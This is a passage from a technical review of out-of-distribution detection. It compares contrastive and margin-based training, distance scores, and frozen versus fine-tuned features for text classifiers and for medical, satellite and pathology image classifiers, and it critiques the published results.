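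One was the supervised contrastive loss. Its gradient becomes very small once the classes are clearly apart, so they designed a second, margin-based loss that acts on the features $h_i$ without scaling them to length 1. For text $i$, with $P(i)$ the other texts of its class and $N(i)$ the texts of other classes in the batch, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \lVert h_i - h_p \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n \in N(i)} \max\bigl(0,\; \xi - \lVert h_i - h_n \rVert^2\bigr)$$

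The margin $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between two texts of the same class in the batch. Suppose each text's feature is a single number, with two favourable reviews at 0 and 2 and two unfavourable ones at 3, so the margin is 4. The review at 0 has a squared distance of 9 from the unfavourable ones and gets no penalty, while the review at 2 has a squared distance of 1 and gets a penalty of 4 − 1 = 3. If all four reviews had identical features, the margin and the contrastive loss would both be zero, so the classification loss has to keep the classes from merging.

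The familiar data were two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they ask for (TREC-10), and the 20 newsgroups. The OOD data came from the other tasks and from four further sets, which include image captions and text for translation. Averaged over the familiar datasets, the results were:

| Score | AUROC, no contrastive loss | Supervised | Margin-based | FPR@95, no contrastive loss | Supervised | Margin-based |
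|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.941 | 0.904 | 0.930 | 35.0% | 46.3% | 33.7% |
| Energy | 0.940 | 0.905 | 0.939 | 34.7% | 43.5% | 31.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.995 | 7.3% | 10.5% | 1.7% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.982 | 0.977 | 0.990 | 9.7% | 13.0% | 3.8% |

Most of the gain comes from changing the score. Replacing softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance lowers the FPR@95 from 35.0% to 7.3% without any contrastive loss, and adding the margin-based loss lowers it further to 1.7%. Adding the loss first lowers it by only 1.3 percentage points, and changing the score then lowers it by another 32. The supervised contrastive loss makes every average worse.

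Neither loss improved how well softmax confidence ranked texts, and the margin-based loss slightly lowered its AUROC. This matches the two-coordinate example for images, which suggested that features can improve without changing how the last layer uses them. Accuracy stayed about the same.

Texts from unseen classes were much harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues left one class out of training and used its texts as OOD data. On the newsgroups, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.772 without a contrastive loss and 0.785 with the margin-based one. On TREC-10, the margin-based loss raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.766, but the FPR@95 worsened from 56% to 61%.

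### A model with no fine-tuning

The OOD sets in the main experiment differ from the familiar ones in style and subject, and a model that has read widely may know those differences already. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, computed distance scores from a smaller RoBERTa without any fine-tuning. They used the familiar texts only to fit the score. The table gives the FPR@95 with the Mahalanobis distance, and its first column of results is an average over the seven OOD sets:

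| Training after pretraining | 20 newsgroups, other datasets OOD | IMDB reviews, SST-2 reviews OOD | News topics, unseen topics OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.4% | 93.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 19.2% | 61.8% | 46.7% |
| Supervised contrastive | 18.5% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| Margin-based contrastive | 15.5% | not given | not given |

Uppaal and colleagues found that the model detected text from another source almost perfectly without fine-tuning. Its features formed one cluster per source. Fine-tuning split the familiar cluster into classes, and unfamiliar texts then tended to fall between the classes. Further fine-tuning made detection worse, so the researchers recommend stopping early.

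The margin-based loss did better than cross-entropy on four of the seven OOD sets and worse on three. This advantage is smaller than the overall improvement Zhou and colleagues reported, although their improvement on the newsgroups was also small, from 7.3% to 6.0%. The two groups also disagree about what counts as unfamiliar. Zhou and colleagues don't treat the two sets of film reviews as OOD to each other, because both contain favourable and unfavourable reviews.

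The order reverses for unseen news topics, where all the texts come from the same source. The model without fine-tuning does little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.550, compared with 0.877 after cross-entropy training. The published results for supervised contrastive training in this test match those for cross-entropy to three decimal places in all eight measurements. That looks like a copying error, so these results are not usable evidence on the contrastive loss.

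The model also cannot classify text without fine-tuning. One could use an unchanged copy to flag text from other sources and a fine-tuned copy to assign classes, but the fine-tuned copy's confidence would be as misleading as before.

### Classifiers built from large language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of contrastive or adversarial training on text classifiers' confidence on unfamiliar inputs. The term "unfamiliar" is also hard to apply. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the training text is so vast that it is hard to say what it leaves out, and suggests defining out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs relative to a specific task instead.

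Results from BERT and RoBERTa may not carry over to larger language models. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and found that their features spread much more evenly across directions than those of the BERT family. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), these models detected OOD text well without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on familiar text could improve them further. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares Llama and Mistral models with contrastively trained RoBERTa models, but it scores the larger models by the likelihood they assign to a text. Because both the models and the scoring method differ, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of contrastive training.

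Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs persists. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) tested language models on identifying fake news without task-specific training. Rewriting the articles in another style pushed accuracy towards or below chance in all nine combinations of model and dataset, while the models stayed confident and their calibration error rose sharply.

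The closest evidence on a remedy comes from guard models, which judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained six of them to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same answer. This is neither contrastive nor adversarial training, since it uses no non-matching examples and doesn't search for the worst paraphrase. Calibration error fell by up to 40%. The researchers also rewrote answers in styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. After training, confident "unsafe" verdicts flipped less often in all six models, but confident "safe" verdicts flipped more often in three.

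*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) does use a search, training a language model to write unusual responses that one reward model rates highly and another rates poorly. Reward models score the quality of answers, but their scores have no fixed scale on which 0.9 should mean a 90% chance of being right. Training on these responses therefore doesn't show how a classifier's stated confidence would change.

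## Evidence from medical, satellite and other specialised images

In tests by Uppaal and colleagues, a language model without fine-tuning detected text from other sources almost perfectly but barely detected unseen topics from the same source. Specialised images show a similar split. Hospitals and mapping agencies often train a classifier on one kind of image, such as X-rays or satellite photographs, whereas CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mix many kinds. A network can tell ships from frogs by colour, texture and background, which also help to reveal unfamiliar images. All chest X-rays share their grey tones and framing, so these properties don't help to tell healthy lungs from diseased ones, and training with labels does little to make the network represent them.

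*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) calls such training data single-domain and distinguishes two kinds of OOD input. In-domain OOD inputs are the same kind of image as the training data but show classes missing from it, such as a satellite photo of a river for a classifier trained only on housing and industry. Out-of-domain OOD inputs are a different kind of image, such as handwritten digits. For an X-ray classifier, even the photographs used as near OOD inputs in the usual benchmarks are out-of-domain.

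### A theorem about discarded information

Yang and colleagues divide each image $x$ into class features $x_y$, which determine the label $y$, and domain features $x_d$, which determine the kind of image. They assume that the two are independent and that training looks for features $z$ that minimise

$$I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$$

Here $I(a;b)$ is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that $a$ gives about $b$. The first term penalises all information the network keeps about the image, and the second rewards information it keeps about the label. The theorem is that among features that keep all the label information, the best ones satisfy $I(x_d; z) = 0$, so they contain no information about the domain.

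The proof compares sizes. Since $z$ is a function of the image, $I(x;z)$ equals the entropy $H(z)$, the average number of bits needed to record $z$. All features that keep the full label information have the same second term, so the best ones have the smallest entropy. This entropy satisfies

$$H(z) = I(x_y; z) + H(z \mid x_y) \geq H(y) + H(z \mid x_y)$$

Using the label itself as the only feature achieves $H(y)$. The optimum therefore has $H(z \mid x_y) = 0$, so the class features alone determine $z$. For six equally common tissue types, $H(y)$ is about 2.6 bits. Features that also recorded whether a slide has a light or dark stain would need up to 3.6 bits without predicting the label any better.

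Both assumptions can fail. If one hospital supplies most of the cancer slides and stains them darker, the stain helps predict the label, so the network will tend to keep information about it. The usual classification loss also does not explicitly penalise $I(x;z)$, and Yang and colleagues accept that real networks may compress only partly.

The theorem shows that training doesn't reward domain information. Even under ideal compression, though, it doesn't prove that the features of foreign images must fall among those of familiar ones, because the mutual information is an average over the training images. A network could give all slides of one tissue type the same features and still give a handwritten digit completely different ones. This network would meet the theorem's conditions, since no digits occur in training, and a distance score would easily flag the digit.

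### Partial compression in a real network

For networks that compress partly, Yang and colleagues turn to Fano's inequality, which links information to errors. Suppose half of the test images are familiar and half come from another domain, so that the domain $D$ is worth one bit. Any detector that uses only the features $z$ then has an error rate $e$ with

$$-e \log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e) \;\geq\; 1 - I(z; D)$$

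If the features contain 0.1 bits of information about the domain, every detector makes errors on at least 32% of the images. With 0.5 bits, the minimum is 11%. A detector can perform well only if the features contain this information, but a poor detector may be failing to use information that is there, as the researchers acknowledge.

For one of their own networks, a classifier of kidney tissue, FPR@95 on out-of-domain images was 76.6% with softmax confidence and 3.8% with the Mahalanobis distance. FPR@95 here is the share of familiar images rejected, as in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. With equal numbers of familiar and OOD images, the error rates are about 41% and 4.4%. By Fano's inequality, these guarantee only about 0.02 bits of domain information for softmax confidence but at least 0.74 bits, out of a possible 1, for the Mahalanobis distance. The features had kept most of the information,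 but softmax confidence captured almost none of it.

### Eleven specialised datasets

The benchmark's 11 familiar datasets cover butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite photographs, clothing, food, garbage, plant leaves, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. For each dataset, Yang and colleagues left out about a third of the classes as in-domain OOD data and repeated the experiment with five random choices of these classes. The out-of-domain data came from eight other datasets, including digits, house numbers, textures and chest X-rays.

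They used cross-entropy to fine-tune a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and a vision transformer pretrained with DINOv2. They also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with the supervised contrastive loss. The table gives the average FPR@95 over all datasets except rocks, which they treated as an outlier.

| Network | Score | Out-of-domain | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Softmax confidence | 38.9% | 61.8% |
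| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 16.2% | 59.9% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | Nearest neighbour | 32.9% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | Mahalanobis | 34.7% | 62.3% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| DINOv2, frozen | Nearest neighbour | 0.9% | 79.7% |

When both networks were scored with nearest neighbours, the contrastively trained one did worse out-of-domain than the ordinarily fine-tuned one, at 32.9% against 25.8% (lower is better). The gap was wider with the Mahalanobis distance. The ordinary network did worse, at 38.9%, when scored with softmax confidence, but comparing that figure with the contrastive network's 32.9% does not isolate the effect of training, because the scores differ too.

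The experiment can't isolate the effect of the loss, because the fine-tuned network started from ImageNet weights and the contrastive one did not. Contrastive training also used random colour changes and turned some images grey, which teaches a network to ignore colour. The experiment provides no evidence on stated confidence either, since the contrastive network had no classification layer.

The two DINOv2 rows are a cleaner comparison because both models start from the same weights. Fine-tuning on labels raised the out-of-domain FPR@95 from 0.9% to 25.4% and lowered the in-domain FPR@95 from 79.7% to 61.9%. This is the paper's best evidence that learning narrow classes makes a network less sensitive to out-of-domain images.

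Using softmax confidence, the colon classifier had an average FPR@95 of 53% over all eight out-of-domain sets. The paper's abstract wrongly gives this as the figure for medical-image models shown handwritten digits. For digits alone, the rate was 38.2%, which is still poor for such an easy distinction. It was 96.1% for textures and only 3.3% for chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues cite chest X-rays as an example of a nearby domain that detectors miss, but their figure of 41% comes from ReAct, a detector that clips large feature values.

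In the satellite tests, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 with softmax confidence was worse at detecting images that didn't come from a satellite (FPR@95 of 49.8%) than unseen types of land use (41.3%). Usually, images that differ more from the training data are easier to detect.

### Filtering by domain first

Frozen features work well for detecting foreign images, and fine-tuned features are better for detecting unseen classes, so Yang and colleagues use both in turn. The first stage computes the distance from an image to its 50th-nearest training image in the frozen DINOv2 features and rejects the image if this distance exceeds a threshold that 99% of the training images stay within. An ordinary detector that uses the classifier's own features then checks the remaining images.

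With nearest neighbours in the second stage, the filter lowered out-of-domain FPR@95 from 25.8% to 2.5% for the fine-tuned ResNet-50 and from 32.9% to 3.2% for the contrastive network. The fine-tuned network's in-domain FPR@95 stayed at about 64%. With the filter in place, the choice between these two training methods hardly matters for out-of-domain images, and neither network gets better at detecting unseen classes.

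The FPR@95 was 6.9% with the Mahalanobis distance, compared with 0.2% with nearest neighbours. This gap is puzzling because frozen features separated the colon images from the out-of-domain sets almost perfectly, so after the filter, the second stage should have had little effect. The way the code combines the two stages may explain the gap.

The filter also depends on clean training data. The rock photographs include one of a marble countertop in a kitchen, and unusual images like this raise the threshold. As a result, the filter lowered the FPR@95 on that dataset only from 61.8% to 52.5%. Moving the threshold from the 99th to the 98th percentile lowered it to 27.9%, but also made the filter reject more of the familiar images.

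The filter's success shows that domain information is useful and that DINOv2 has it. Yang and colleagues also regard it as strong evidence for their theory, but DINOv2 learned from a far larger collection of images than the other networks did, so the result doesn't show that ideal compression explains what they lack.

### Few directions, masked signals

The same group measured the compression directly in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, published in March 2026. If $s_i$ is the share of the features' variance along direction $i$, the effective rank is

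$$r = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i s_i \log s_i\Bigr)$$

Features with four equally strong directions have an effective rank of 4, but if the directions' shares of the total strength are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective rank is about 2.6. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but after fine-tuning on six types of colon tissue, their effective rank was only 5.2. On six of the eight datasets tested, the effective rank was close to the number of classes.

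This confirms that the features of familiar images vary in very few directions. It is less clear that the low rank causes the detection failures, and rank alone doesn't predict which detectors will fail. The kidney-tissue network had a rank of 5.3 and an out-of-domain FPR@95 of 3.7% with the Mahalanobis distance, whereas the rock network had a rank of 308 and an FPR@95 of 46.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the rock dataset has only about 1,550 training images and its classifier was right 67% of the time.

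The group also measured how far features extend outside the main directions. In 38 of 40 fine-tuned networks, the features of OOD images extended further than those of familiar images. The signal was therefore usually present, though it may be too small to affect an ordinary distance much.

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, recover such signals without retraining. They split the features into the main directions and the remaining ones, compute a nearest-neighbour distance in each group, divide each distance by its usual spread on familiar images, and add the results. Suppose distances typically vary by 10 in the main directions and by 0.1 in the remaining ones. If an OOD image is 1 further away than usual in the remaining directions, that shift is negligible in a combined distance but ten times the usual spread in those directions.

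This lowered the FPR@95 of a CIFAR-100 classifier shown handwritten digits from 31.3% to 2.3%. The network was the same, so ordinary training had hidden the signal without erasing it. CIFAR-100 contains many kinds of objects, so the failure isn't limited to single-domain data. On ImageNet, the average FPR@95 fell only slightly, from 57.1% to 54.6%.

### Teacher-guided training

*Beyond the Class Subspace* also proposes a way to put domain information back during training. A frozen DINOv2 network, the teacher, turns each training image into features. The method removes the directions that separate the class averages and keeps the remainder $u(x)$. A small extra network $h$ then has to predict this remainder from the classifier's features $z$, so the total loss is

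$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\bigl[1 - \cos\bigl(h(z),\, u(x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

After training, one discards both the teacher and the extra network, so the classifier costs no more to run than before.

With nearest neighbours, a ResNet-50's average out-of-domain FPR@95 fell from 35.0% to 22.7%, and its in-domain figure fell from 70.3% to 68.4%. Results with softmax confidence varied widely. The out-of-domain figure improved from 53.0% to 21.6% on colon tissue but worsened from 19.7% to 53.7% on clothing. When the classifier was a DINOv2 network, the nearest-neighbour figure fell only from 31.9% to 30.0%, perhaps because the classifier had little new to learn from the teacher.

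These results fit the diagnosis, since adding domain information improved detection on average. However, the teacher may have improved the features in general. Accuracy on rocks, for example, rose from 66.5% to 74.2%. Copying a different part of the teacher's features would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

The paper includes supervised contrastive training as well and concludes that it doesn't cure the collapse. For the two medical datasets, the evidence depends on the score and even on the paper. These are the out-of-domain FPR@95s, where the cross-entropy figures from the two papers agree to within 0.2 points:

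| Images and score | Cross-entropy | Contrastive, December 2025 | Contrastive, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon, nearest neighbour | 13% | 22% | 22% |
| Colon, Mahalanobis | 13% | 57% | 4% |
| Kidney, nearest neighbour | 32% | 62% | 54% |
| Kidney, Mahalanobis | 4% | 64% | 0% |

Both papers found contrastive training worse than cross-entropy with nearest neighbours. With the Mahalanobis distance, contrastive training was far worse in the first paper and better in the second, although the group used nearly the same training recipe in both. The Mahalanobis results can't show which training method is better until someone resolves this conflict.

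### Pathology slides

*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) tested a related idea on images closer to clinical work. The study used archived slides from five collections, with two common lung cancers as the familiar classes. A frozen network that had been trained contrastively to match slides with written reports turned each slide into 768 numbers. The researchers trained a small classifier on these numbers and applied 40 existing detectors, some of which changed how the classifier was trained.

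Their own detector, ZIO, needs no further training. For each cancer, it averages the features of a text description with those of one example slide, then scores a new slide by its highest cosine similarity to these averages. The table shows the FPR@95, here the share of OOD slides accepted. In the first results column, the OOD slides have a stain that marks particular proteins instead of the standard stain.

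| Detector | Different stain | Breast cancer | Pancreatic cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.5% | 82.3% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 71.4% | 77.2% | 77.0% |
| CIDER (contrastive) | 91.0% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 52.5% | 41.6% | 33.0% |
| ZIO | 0.1% | 22.6% | 17.3% |

The frozen features clearly distinguish the stains, yet detectors built on a classifier of the two cancers missed most of the differently stained slides. This supports the practical part of Yang and colleagues' diagnosis but doesn't test their theorem, because Kahya and colleagues didn't measure what information the classifier kept, and ZIO also uses text that the other detectors lack. CIDER did better than softmax confidence on breast cancer but worse on the differently stained slides, so contrastive training on top of good features was not a general remedy. Outlier exposure with kidney-cancer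 slides helped only slightly.

The study also qualifies Yang and colleagues' conclusion that one set of features can't work for both foreign images and unseen classes. ZIO used a single frozen set for both and detected rare lung cancers with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the Mahalanobis distance. A likely reason is that its features come from pathology slides, whereas DINOv2 learned from general photographs.

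Text descriptions have a weakness too, because the name of a cancer doesn't specify a stain. When Kahya and colleagues made the protein-stained slides the familiar class and used brain-tumour slides with the standard stain as OOD data, text alone had an AUROC of 0.15. Adding a single example slide raised it to almost 1.

### Classifiers in use

None of these four papers tests adversarial training, whether with correct labels or with a penalty on confidence, and none follows a classifier in daily use. Yang and colleagues give the example of a pathology classifier that receives chest X-rays because of mislabelled data, but they use it to show what can go wrong and don't document an incident. Hoffmann and Klein's test on later brain scans is closer to real conditions, but it evaluated other remedies.

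Records from a working hospital could show how often unfamiliar images arrive, what they look like and how confident the classifier was. If the hospital replaced one classifier with another, the records would be weak evidence about the training method, because scanners, patients and staff may also have changed. A fair test would run two classifiers on the same incoming images. They would have the same architecture, starting weights and training data, and differ only in the contrastive or adversarial part of their training.

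Such a test would need many images. If one scan in 1,000 is unfamiliar, 10,000 scans contain about ten, and a difference between catching seven and catching nine of them could easily be due to chance. Someone would also have to check a random sample of the scans that both classifiers accepted with high confidence, because if doctors review only the low-confidence scans, the records will leave out the confident errors that the training is meant to prevent.
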